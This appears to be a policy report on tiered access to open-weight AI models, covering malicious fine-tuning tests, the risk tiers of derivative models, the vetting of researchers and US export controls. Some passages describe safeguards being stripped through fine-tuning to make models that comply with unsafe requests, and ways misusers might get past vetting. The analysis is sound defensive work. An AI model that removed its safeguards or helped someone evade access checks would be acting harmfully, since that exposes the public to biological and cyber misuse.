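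Evaluators can modify a model before testing it to estimate how capable a determined user could make it. The best-known example is OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss before its release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes malicious fine-tuning, in which OpenAI researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used tasks related to creating biological threats, for which the model could browse the web, and hacking puzzles in a programming environment. The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below the "High" risk level of its own safety framework.

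METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method. OpenAI's experiments covered two of the three risk categories it tracks. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release it.

This testing is expensive, and the best score is only a lower bound on what someone else might achieve, because people who modify the model later may have better data, better methods or more time. One participant in the forum discussion *AI companies should be safety testing the most capable* said that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on the day of release. A hub could allow for this by giving a stricter tier to any model that comes close to a threshold, though it would have to guess how large the margin should be.

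### How rarely developers test for this

In a RAND review titled *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. They argue that existing practices, largely designed for closed models, fail to account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches and check the 37 families against four criteria, PE1 to PE4. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

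This measures what developers did, so it doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous. Some may be too weak for the missing tests to matter. But a hub that required all four criteria before assigning a tier could have assigned one to only one of the 37 families. For the rest, it would have had to run the tests itself, guess, or use a strict tier until evidence arrived. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites the RAND review among its evidence that developers rarely test open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning. It adds that researchers don't yet know how to estimate the worst case rigorously, so more diligence by developers would solve only part of the problem.

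It is unclear whether governments are providing the independent assessors that MAIAM needs. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) says the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, although the administration has disclosed little about the review. If so, the assessors would have to come from somewhere else, at least in the United States.

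### One biology model, graded twice

Suppose a university group trains a model with a few billion weights on public protein and genome sequences from many forms of life, using about 10²³ operations. The model only answers prompts. The group offers it for research but has not tested its designs in a laboratory or evaluated it for dangerous capabilities.

The model almost exactly matches the example for level 2 in NTI's framework. Its breadth counts against it, but it contains no new experimental data and nobody has confirmed that its designs work. At that level, identifiable, legitimate users could download it and share it with other such users.

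Suppose a second group, with an authorised copy, fine-tunes the model on its own laboratory measurements of a virus that doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. The new version is much less general, but it designs variants that get past the immunity many patients already have, which would make gene therapy available to more people. The derivative moves up a level, to level 3, because NTI's example for that level is a model of this type. Users now need a reason for access, and nobody may pass the file on.

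MAIAM has no numerical cut-offs, so the grades below are a reading of Toh and Jain's criteria.

| Axis | Original model | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Tier 1 on compute; no dangerous-capability evidence | The same, because fine-tuning adds little compute |
| Autonomy | Tier 1 (level 0) | Tier 1 (level 0) |
| Domain consequence | Tier 2, for biological design | Tier 2 |
| Usage and safety | Tier 2, offered for research | Tier 2, if still offered for research |
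| **Highest tier indicated** | **Tier 2** | **Tier 2** |

The frameworks roughly agree on the original model. Tier 2 with no safety evidence means the narrowest access that Tier 2 allows, either a gated download or hosted access, which is similar to NTI's level 2. MAIAM lets an assessor provisionally promote the model to Tier 3 instead, which would be much stricter than NTI and would stop public downloads entirely.

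NTI and MAIAM treat the fine-tuned version differently. Under NTI, the new data raises its level. Under MAIAM, it stays in the same tier unless someone pays for an evaluation that reveals the added ability, because the change doesn't show up in compute, autonomy or declared purpose. MAIAM would move it to at least Tier 3 if a company offered the same file for operational use in designing therapies, because that is operational deployment in a high-consequence domain. NTI would keep the file at level 3 in both cases and consider the company's purpose when deciding whether to approve the company as a user.

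NTI's approach seems better suited to this example because the new laboratory data changed the model's abilities, but it depends on somebody noticing or declaring the data. MAIAM is better for general-purpose systems, particularly agents, since NTI's scenarios are all biological and Carter and Butchello do not use autonomy to set a level.

The frameworks also differ in their highest tiers. Even at level 4, NTI permits a researcher with a suitable project to receive the weights, though Carter and Butchello mention, as an extra precaution, protected platforms that prevent downloading. MAIAM's Tier 3 seems designed to keep the weights with the host. A hub that adopted MAIAM's criteria would therefore need to decide separately whether to release weights in its strictest tier.

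### Whether a grade carries over to derivatives

Toh and Jain's main argument against releasing frontier weights is that an evaluation applies only to the version tested. After a developer publishes a model that passed, other people can produce versions that would have failed, and nobody evaluates those before use. This problem also affects their own scheme and any tiered hub, because the tier assigned to the original might be wrong for most versions derived from it.

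Modified versions are common. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method to stop them from refusing requests, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a peer-reviewed study with a wider scope, drew on 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models and tested 20 of the models on prompts about topics such as election disinformation and criminal instruction. Unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the unsafe requests on average, and modified models complied with substantially more.

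The 6,000 models are about 0.2% of the 3 million on Hugging Face. The study also measured willingness to answer, and a model that agrees to everything may still be too weak to be dangerous. These figures are good evidence that safeguards don't survive release, but they show little about how many dangerous models are in circulation.

That distinction gives defenders of tiering their best reply. If testers grade a model as though its safeguards were already gone, removing them doesn't change the correct tier, and every uncensored copy can take the same grade as the original. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning took this approach and also tried to add abilities. Testing without safeguards was necessary because, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), gpt-oss has none designed to resist tampering. The reply works less well for the gene-therapy model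 above, because the second group trained it on measurements that nobody had made before its release, so pre-release testers could not have done the same.

Another option is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its pretraining data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update that November, called this more robust than techniques applied after pretraining, but judged protections for open-weight models immature overall. Casper and colleagues describe mixed results. Some experiments greatly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological risk, and one filtering method used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, but the filtering tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better when developers remove a whole scientific field than when they remove narrow topics. It may be a poor fit for hacking, where attackers and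 defenders need much the same knowledge. A hub could reasonably give a looser tier to a model with well-tested filtering. Filtering is less attractive for biological design tools, since the data that raises the risk is often what makes them useful.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* gives a different reply, that the problem isn't specific to open weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an API, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way too, so restricting downloads doesn't remove the underlying vulnerability. That's true, but Toh and Jain point out that a company hosting the model can detect the attack and cut off the customer. This is a large practical difference if the company monitors for such attacks.

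What remains is to decide how a derivative gets its tier when nobody has tested it. The obvious default is inheritance, in which the derivative takes at least its parent's level:

level of derivative = max(level of parent, level measured for the derivative itself).

Suppose someone fine-tunes the level 2 sequence model so that it only predicts which proteins interact. On its own, the new version looks like NTI's level 1 example, so the hub might make it public. But its weights may still hold much of what the parent learnt, which further fine-tuning could bring back. Inheritance prevents this loophole by keeping the new version at level 2. The drawback is that people who make harmless specialised versions must restrict access to them or pay for tests that show the parent's abilities are really gone.

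Inheritance also requires the hub to know the parent, which uploaders do not always declare. *Witness Overlap* (2026) studies how to tell which model in a family descends from which. Its set of language models contains 16 base models and 160 descendants, none with more than 8 billion weights, so it is unclear how well such methods would work on the much larger models that a hub would most want to restrict. A reliable ancestry test would let the hub apply the parent's level to an undeclared descendant, but it would not show whether the descendant had gained a new ability. To find that out, the hub would need to require holders to report any new training data, as the gene-therapy group could easily do, and retest the models where the data looked relevant.

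## Checking the researchers who ask for weights

Before a host shares the weights of a model in the vetted-researcher tier, it has to establish who the applicant is, where they work, what they want the model for, and whether they can protect it. Reviewers tend to treat these as a single judgement about whether somebody is a legitimate researcher, but an applicant can pass three and fail the fourth. For example, a virologist with a real post and a funded project may still plan to keep the weights on a laptop that she takes to conferences.

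### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Government ID | Who the applicant is | A forged or stolen document; it proves nothing about their work |
| Institutional email | Where they work | Students, visitors and former staff may have an address, and an intruder can take one over |
| ORCID record, a free public identifier that links a researcher to their publications | Who they are and whether they do research | Researchers register themselves, so an impostor can set up a record in someone else's name |
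| Signing official, a person who can bind the institution to a contract | Where they work | The official may know nothing about how the laboratory handles files |
| References | Where they work and what they plan to do | The applicant usually picks the referees |
| Project proposal | What they want the model for | Anyone who knows the field can write a plausible one |
| Committee review | What they want the model for, and sometimes how they will protect it | Members mostly judge the documents in front of them |

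Only committee review does much to show whether an applicant can protect the file, and then only if the committee asks about storage.

Organisations that already check researchers usually combine several kinds of evidence. OSG, a US consortium that shares computing power among universities, requires an email address from a US research institution that receives federal funding. Applicants must also either hold computing time awarded through a national review, or have published recently and be listed as research staff on their department's website. An impostor would need to control the mailbox of a real, publishing scientist. OSG can manage without strong evidence about purpose or storage because it lends computer time, which it can take back.

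Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, relies more on the institution's history. According to its *Account approval and verification*, Prolific should automatically approve an account if the institution has used the service before. Staff review everyone else, and they ask people without an institutional address what kinds of study they want to run and why. This saves staff time, but researchers at institutions new to Prolific wait longer.

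### NTI's checks at each risk level

The NTI framework described earlier, which grades biological AI tools from level 1 to level 4, suggests checks for people who request access. They are cumulative, so an applicant for a level 4 tool should also pass the checks for levels 2 and 3.

| Risk level | Checks that Carter and Butchello add |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | An automated check of an email address or phone number. Evidence of a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in the tools, such as an institutional email, membership or a reasonable explanation. For an unfamiliar institution, a website or other public information |
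| 3 | A phone or video call, or government ID. Evidence that the applicant belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, an ORCID record, conference participation or an employer with a relevant mission. A training module on preventing misuse, if one exists |
| 4 | Grant or other funding documents. Evidence that the institution supports or oversees the project. A conversation with someone else there who knows the plans |

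Level 2 mainly concerns where the applicant works, level 3 adds firmer proof of identity, and level 4 tests the applicant's purpose. Level 3 users are supposed to have a reason for access, but the checks mostly infer it from the fact that the applicant is a scientist. No level checks where the applicant will keep the weights or who else can access them, which is a serious omission because level 4 users can download the full model. Carter and Butchello mention cybersecurity requirements only as something a hosting platform could help developers to set.

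The checks are adapted from those of companies that make synthetic DNA, which have screened customers for years. For a harmless sequence, these companies do roughly what NTI suggests at level 2. For a sequence that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, they often ask for documents proving that the institution is legitimate and a signed approval from its biosafety officer, which is more than NTI suggests even at level 4. The gap is defensible, since a design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, and the DNA company gets another chance to refuse. But sending weights is riskier in one way than shipping a DNA order, because the recipient can copy them for everyone.

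NTI leaves room for judgement by letting a "reasonable explanation" replace other evidence at levels 2 and 3. This helps capable people who lack the usual credentials, but also people who lie well. One of NTI's interviewees wanted a human, not an automated check, to weigh these explanations. Carter and Butchello accept that decisions will ultimately rest on the good faith of the people making them.

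### Lessons from six projects

Before writing the framework, Carter and Butchello interviewed people from six projects that had restricted access to biological data or tools, or were considering it. The two US national laboratories had the least trouble, since they already employed lawyers, contract staff and people who vet collaborators. One of them never releases its model of how epidemics spread in the United States, and instead runs scenarios for federal agencies and briefs them on the results.

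Smaller projects found it harder to check users. One international organisation has a tool that disguises dangerous genetic sequences so that researchers can test whether DNA companies' screening catches them. It plans to verify each user's identity, link to the life sciences and reasons for requesting the tool, and to have everyone sign an agreement. It expects to spend staff time on every user and to pay legal fees. A small foundation that shares datasets has so far managed without formal checks because it deals mostly with people it knows.

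Several projects judged risk case by case with little guidance, so they struggled to explain why a user had to meet a particular standard. Some also had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold, because many journals and funders expect authors to share their data and tools openly.

Vetting was therefore easiest for projects with few applicants, familiar applicants or a large staff. A large model hub might have the staff, but it would have neither of the other advantages. Carter and Butchello suggest that platforms could form around a common funder or collaboration, whose membership would already provide some evidence of legitimacy. A hub could similarly accept applicants whom such a group vouches for. This would save a lot of work, but the vetting would be only as reliable as that of the least careful group the hub accepts.

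### How OpenAI vets users of hosted models

OpenAI's trusted-access programmes are a useful comparison because they require stricter checks for more dangerous abilities, although users never receive weights. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes how OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind, its model family for biology and drug discovery, to business customers in the United States in April and to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

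According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company grants access only after reviewing whether an organisation has a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model, suitable governance and the ability to control who uses it. It also verifies that non-government applicants are real businesses and screens them for legal compliance. Together, these checks address all four questions, including the one missing from NTI's list.

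The review matters a great deal because OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and made trusted access the main safeguard. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon, but no automated monitor blocks its answers in real time. The company looks for misuse afterwards and can narrow or revoke a customer's access.

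OpenAI has since gone further with GPT-Rosalind-6, released on 30 October. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that this model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model, with no extra training. Only the limits on its answers and the list of permitted users differ. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions, against 29.2% for Astra. A company that hosts a model can thus serve the same weights to two groups under different limits. A hub can't do this with a download, so its reviewers should assume that every successful applicant will have the least restricted version.

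OpenAI also divides access more finely than a download gate could. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday scientific work, with stricter monitoring, and a Research tier for advanced biology that requires separate approval. One authorised person applies for the organisation, and a verified owner or administrator must then accept the terms. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced the Rosalind Academic Plan in October. Under this plan, the head of a laboratory at a US university applies for the laboratory. Approval covers only that laboratory, so an email address at the same university does not by itself give other researchers access.

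Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, accepts individuals and organisations. Individual applicants go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer check like those banks run on new clients, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. There are two levels, Blue and Red, and approval for Blue doesn't include Red. OpenAI says on its form for organisations, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse and that they work in combination with its other safeguards.

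### What a download adds

Vetting mistakes are much easier to correct when access is hosted. OpenAI recently found a technical fault in how it had verified some individual Daybreak Blue accounts, so it removed their access and told the users to apply again. If a hub found the same fault after releasing weights, anyone who should have failed the check would still have a copy.

The same difference affects contracts. Organisations that want to use OpenAI's main models for biology with fewer restrictions must accept the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must show that they are authorised to apply for the organisation and that the research fits its mission. The organisation promises to control insider risk, for example by regularly reviewing who has access, and to report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can then close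 the account. If the same reporting duty applied to downloaded weights, the hub would learn of a leak sooner but could do little beyond warning people and pursuing the holder.

A reviewer of download requests therefore needs to find out beforehand much of what a hosting company can learn by watching. This would include:

- which computers will hold the file, who can log in to them, and whether anyone can copy the file to another device;
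- the name of every person who will have access, since approving a whole laboratory leaves the hub unable to say who the holders are;
- whether the applicant plans to fine-tune the model, on what data, and what will happen to the new version;
- when the project ends and who will confirm that the laboratory has deleted its copies.

The hub can't verify the last of these, but it can at least require a named person to sign for it. Existing download schemes require much less. Google DeepMind, for instance, offers AlphaFold 3's weights to people who demonstrate an academic or other non-commercial affiliation, which mainly shows where they work.

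### An illustration with 100,000 applicants

Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people apply for a model and 10 of them intend to misuse it. The check catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else.

On average the check refuses nine misusers and admits one. It also refuses 5% of the 99,990 honest applicants, or about 5,000 people. Reviewing all 100,000 applications at 30 minutes each takes 50,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 28 full-time reviewers. A popular model could attract that many requests, though a demanding form would discourage many applicants.

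Only about 1 in 560 of the people refused meant any harm. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence against anyone, and a hub that shared its list of refused applicants with other hubs would mostly spread suspicion of honest people.

The figure of one admitted misuser is also an average. If the check has a 90% chance of catching each of the ten independently, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of catching them all, and a 65% chance of letting at least one through. Someone admitted to a hosted model has one account, which the host may later close, but someone who downloads the weights can send them to the misusers whom the reviewers turned away. To have a 90% chance of stopping all ten, the check would have to catch about 99% of misusers.

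Shrinking the pool would save work but not solve this problem. If only 1,000 people applied, including the same 10 misusers, the reviews would take 500 hours and wrongly refuse about 50 people, but on average one misuser would still get in. Thirty minutes per review is also not a generous estimate, because a reviewer who followed NTI's level 4 checks would have to read funding documents and reach a second person at the institution. At two hours each, reviewing the original pool would take 200,000 hours.

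The 90% figure is probably optimistic for the applicants who matter most. Checks of identity and affiliation work best against people pretending to be scientists, and do little against a real scientist with a grant who means harm or decides to cause it after approval. Error rates would also be hard to measure in a real programme, because successful misusers stay quiet and reviewers rarely learn what a refused applicant would have done.

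### Appeals

An appeal is the obvious remedy for 5,000 wrong refusals. Suppose everyone refused can appeal to a second reviewer, who has the same error rates as the first and makes mistakes independently.

| | One check | One check and one appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants refused | about 5,000 | about 250 |
| Misusers admitted, on average | 1 | 1.9 |
| Hours of review | 50,000 | about 52,500 |

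The appeal takes little time and admits most of the honest applicants who were first rejected, but it nearly doubles the number of misusers who get through. It would probably help fewer honest applicants than this, because a second reviewer may distrust an unfamiliar university for the same reason as the first. The appeal would work better if the second reviewer had to gather new evidence, for example by phoning the applicant's head of department, instead of rereading the form. Unlimited attempts would be a mistake, because a misuser with a 10% chance each time would have a 27% chance of success within three tries.

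Some applicants to OpenAI's Daybreak may submit their verification again, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a decision or give details about the checks behind it. GPT-Rosalind applicants who want to ask about a decision follow the instructions in their notice and can contact support if the next step is unclear.

Applicants elsewhere have complained of unexplained refusals, as in the public appeals to Meta described earlier. The user in *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* already had the model through Meta's own website, and asked whether the refusal on Hugging Face was intentional. These anecdotes come from a few people who were annoyed enough to write, so they can't show how often reviewers make mistakes. But the Llama case does clearly show that two routes to the same weights can lead to opposite decisions.

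A host has some reason not to explain a rejection in detail, since the explanation would help an impostor prepare a better application. It could still tell applicants which of the four questions they failed. Someone who learns that the reviewer could not confirm their employer knows to send a letter from the employer, and someone planning misuse learns little they could not have guessed.

### Forged, borrowed and reusable credentials

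An application is easiest to forge where the applicant supplies the evidence. NTI suggests looking up the website of an unfamiliar institution, but anyone can build a website for an institute that doesn't exist. Calling a second person at the institution is a much better check, provided the reviewer finds the number independently, because an accomplice may answer a number the applicant supplies. NTI reserves this call for level 4, although it would be just as useful at level 3.

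Another way to get the weights is to steal the account of somebody who has already passed the checks. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key with a login credential that can't be copied to another device, and it checks the model of each key at registration. Users who stop meeting the requirement can lose their approval and must be verified again to regain it. A model hub could easily adopt this, and it would help prevent someone from downloading weights with only a stolen password or token. But the downloaded file works without the key, and a key doesn't stop an approved person from logging in and letting a colleague use the machine.

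Organisation-level approval leaves a similar gap. The analyst Litan told IT Brew that the ID check for OpenAI's API verified organisations, not individual users (*OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts*, 2025). GPT-Rosalind's customers must restrict the model to authorised users and may not share credentials, which partly fills the gap. Hugging Face's click-through gate has the opposite weakness, since it approves individual accounts without confirming their institutions. A vetted download needs both an institution that accepts responsibility and a list of named people.

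Hubs could reduce the workload by accepting each other's checks. If each of the 100,000 applicants in the illustration wanted four models, reviewing every request separately would take 200,000 hours, while reviewing each applicant once would take 50,000. But a mistake that let a misuser in or kept an honest researcher out would then apply to all four models. Identity and employment are the best checks to reuse because they don't depend on the model. The researcher's purpose does, and the protection a laboratory needs may, so reviewers should ask about both each time.

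### Who bears the cost

Wrong refusals will not be spread evenly across applicants. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy tend to favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Suppose the 5% error rate in the illustration is an average of 2% for applicants from well-known institutions and 20% for everyone else. Well-known institutions would then supply five-sixths of the applicants. The overall rate would look quite acceptable to the hub, but the remaining sixth of applicants would receive two-thirds of the wrong refusals, about 3,300 of them.

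Students usually need an adviser to apply for them. Chameleon's *PI Eligibility*, the rules of a computing service for researchers, excludes most graduate students from leading a project and requires their adviser to apply instead. This is sensible for restricted weights, since the adviser can take responsibility for storing them, but it leaves out students whose adviser isn't interested in the model. Independent researchers are worse off because they have no institution to sign for them. OpenAI lets individuals apply for Daybreak but offers GPT-Rosalind only to organisations. A hub that gave weights to individuals would have nobody else to hold responsible if they lost control of the file.

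Security conditions also cost money. A drug company probably has background checks and someone who watches for insider threats, but a four-person group in a small department probably doesn't. Some of this burden is avoidable. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes a pandemic preparedness programme in which OpenAI pays for access and accepts applications from academic, non-profit and smaller teams. Paying a poor laboratory's storage costs would do more for fair access to weights than waiving the requirement to store them safely.

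The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, faces the same problem with a planned AI platform for researchers and health officials around the world. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, want clear, objective criteria fixed in advance. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 stressed that judgements about who is trustworthy must depend on context. It seems possible to do both by fixing what an applicant must prove and leaving open which documents will prove it. For example, the criteria could require a senior colleague to confirm the project, which can apply anywhere, unlike a list of approved email domains.

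Lists of recognised academic email addresses already cause trouble for access to things much less dangerous than weights. In *Academic email not recognized*, a doctoral student at a Greek university could not apply for a research account with Roboflow, an image-recognition company, because its system did not recognise the university's address. In *Verification of Academic Email*, jade (2024), a student at a French school, had to ask on a forum whether the school's address would count for ROSIE, a protein-modelling service. These are also single anecdotes, and a staff member could settle such cases in minutes if the service had one available.

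Some researchers may not want to apply. One of NTI's interviewees said scientists might hesitate to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. NTI also heard that some foreign researchers could find it hard to join a platform run by the US government. Proof of good character doesn't help applicants who are excluded because of their country. CeciliaGG (2024), in *Institute for academic email recognition*, found that ROSIE rejected a Cuban institute's email address because of US sanctions.

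## Screening downloads by country and sanctions list

A US host may be legally barred from sending the file to an applicant even if a reviewer is satisfied with their identity, employer, purpose and security. ROSIE's refusal of the Cuban institute was one such case. The most relevant US laws are export controls and financial sanctions, which apply to different people.

### Export controls and sanctions

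The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology, including many with both civilian and military uses. The licensing rules apply only to items "subject to" the regulations. Whether such an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS publishes a list of sensitive items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). An unlisted item usually needs no licence unless it is going to an embargoed country, to a prohibited use such as certain weapons work, or to a recipient on the Entity List. The Entity List names mostly foreign companies, universities and other bodies that BIS considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. For many of them, the licence requirement covers everything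 subject to the regulations, including unlisted items.

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs financial sanctions. US persons may not deal with anyone on its list of Specially Designated Nationals, and they need its permission for most dealings with a few places, such as Cuba and Iran. US persons are citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. The ban also covers companies at least half owned by listed people, even if the companies themselves are not on the list.

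Congress exempted "informational materials", such as publications and films, from most sanctions. OFAC's regulations on Iran do not extend this exemption to software subject to the EAR. A model's status under export law may therefore affect its treatment under sanctions law, though it seems to be an open question whether weights are informational materials.

If a German laboratory uploads a restricted model to a hub with servers in Virginia, the file is subject to the EAR while it is in the United States, despite its German origin. When a user in Brazil downloads it, the hub is the most obvious exporter because it sends the file abroad. But on a site like Hugging Face the laboratory decides who gets access, and the regulations were not written for that arrangement, so a careful hub would assume that it is responsible. The user also takes on duties, because sending the file to another country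 would be a re-export. US sanctions law binds the hub if it is a US company, along with any US citizens at the laboratory. An American who uploads restricted weights to a server in Paris has probably exported them before anyone downloads a copy.

### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS created ECCN 4E091, a control specifically for model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned advanced chips. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because BIS considered compute a reasonable proxy for performance. The university biology model in the earlier example used 10²³ operations, a thousandth of that threshold.

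The rule exempted open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, even above the threshold. The control would therefore have loosened automatically as public models improved. But it also covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to the EAR, and fine-tuning or compressing such weights did not change their status, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud companies that they could be aiding a violation if they helped train such a model for customers based in most countries.

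BIS never enforced any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance requirements were due to take effect, it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal rescission came when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, although some accounts date it to the announcement. The new rule removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the provision on weights produced abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

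The new rule restricts chips and the data centres that rent them out, and neither law firm reports a replacement for 4E091. The US control list therefore seems to have had no entry specifically for model weights at the start of December 2026. That could change, since BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

### Whether a gate brings a model under licensing

Most open-weight models are not subject to the EAR, because the regulations exclude anything "published". Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The exceptions are certain encryption software and files for making firearms. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a US national laboratory's summary of the provision, lists posting on public internet sites as one way to publish. The Code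 of Federal Regulations (2024) has the same wording, so the test is older than the AI Diffusion Rule.

The exclusion for published items applies only if the public can get the item and those who get it are free to pass it on. A vetted-researcher tier meets neither condition. The NTI framework's levels 2, 3 and 4 all limit or prohibit passing on a full model, so a tool at any of those levels would probably not count as published. The table applies both conditions to the tiers defined earlier.

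| How the host releases the weights | Can the public get them? | Can users pass them on? | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public download with a permissive licence | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the plain wording |
| Click-through gate with automatic approval and a permissive licence | Yes, after filling in a form | Yes | Probably |
| Click-through gate with a licence that bars some recipients | Most people | Only to some people | Doubtful |
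| Identity-verified access | Only people whose identity the host confirms | Depends on the terms | Doubtful |
| Vetted-researcher access | No | No | No |

Only the first and last rows are close to settled. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* lists a website that the public can reach "with no access controls" as an example of publicly available material. If that were the test, material behind a form that accepts everyone might lose the exclusion. But the page is guidance for the university's own staff, and the criteria in § 734.7 concern availability and onward sharing.

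Moving an existing model from public download to a vetted tier differs from releasing a new one there, because the existing model's weights would probably still count as published. The exclusion applies to something that "has been made available", and earlier public copies would still be in circulation. The model's effective tier would still be 0 for much the same reason. A version that the developer fine-tuned after the move, and gave only to vetted researchers, would never have been published. These are inferences from the wording, and BIS could read it differently.

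A model that loses the exclusion becomes subject to the EAR, but its host doesn't necessarily need a licence to share it. With 4E091 gone, restricted weights would usually be an unlisted item, so the host would need licences mainly for embargoed countries, prohibited uses and recipients on the Entity List. A biological design tool might be an exception if BIS treated it as technology for producing a listed pathogen. A university on the Entity List can download a public model from a US hub without an export licence, but the hub would typically need one to give the university a model released only to vetted researchers.

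The export rules give developers an incentive to publish dangerous models openly, because publishing takes a model outside the rules, while restricting access creates legal duties for every copy sent. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A vetted download is one of the few points where a host could enforce both its own conditions and the government's.

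### Control by letter

BIS can restrict a particular model without a list entry by sending the company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain exports now require a licence. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to the company's Mythos and Fable models. Press reports linked the letter to a way of bypassing the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the demonstration the company had reviewed found only minor, already known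 flaws, which other public models could also find.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and their foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, as reported in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

Mayer Brown considers several parts of the directive to be novel. The directive applied to hosted models, but BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, on which the industry relies, that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, implies that BIS lacked that power. In November, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) made the same point about the new chip rule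 and noted that the bill still had not become law. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June directive, partly on the ground that it exceeded the government's powers.

Most of that argument would not help a host that sends out files, since a download does transfer something. Another objection would still apply, because the law defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and the Anthropic letter did not identify that item. The letter relied partly on a provision about foreign military intelligence, which covers only items subject to the EAR. Under that provision, BIS could send a similar letter about weights in a vetted tier, but not about published weights unless it also changed the definition of "published".

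The First Amendment may also limit download screening. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway.

### Foreign researchers inside a university

Under the EAR, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Permanent residents and people with asylum are generally outside this rule. For example, if a professor at a US university has an approved copy of restricted weights and gives a doctoral student from abroad access to the file, the university needs a licence whenever it would need one to send the same technology to the student's country. For most nationalities, the university would not need one if the technology is unlisted.

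The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not compiled software, so whether it applies to weights depends on how they are classified. BIS treated weights as technology under entry 4E091 (the "E" stands for technology), but that entry is gone, so a university has less guidance. If weights are more like compiled software, the student's access might not be a deemed export.

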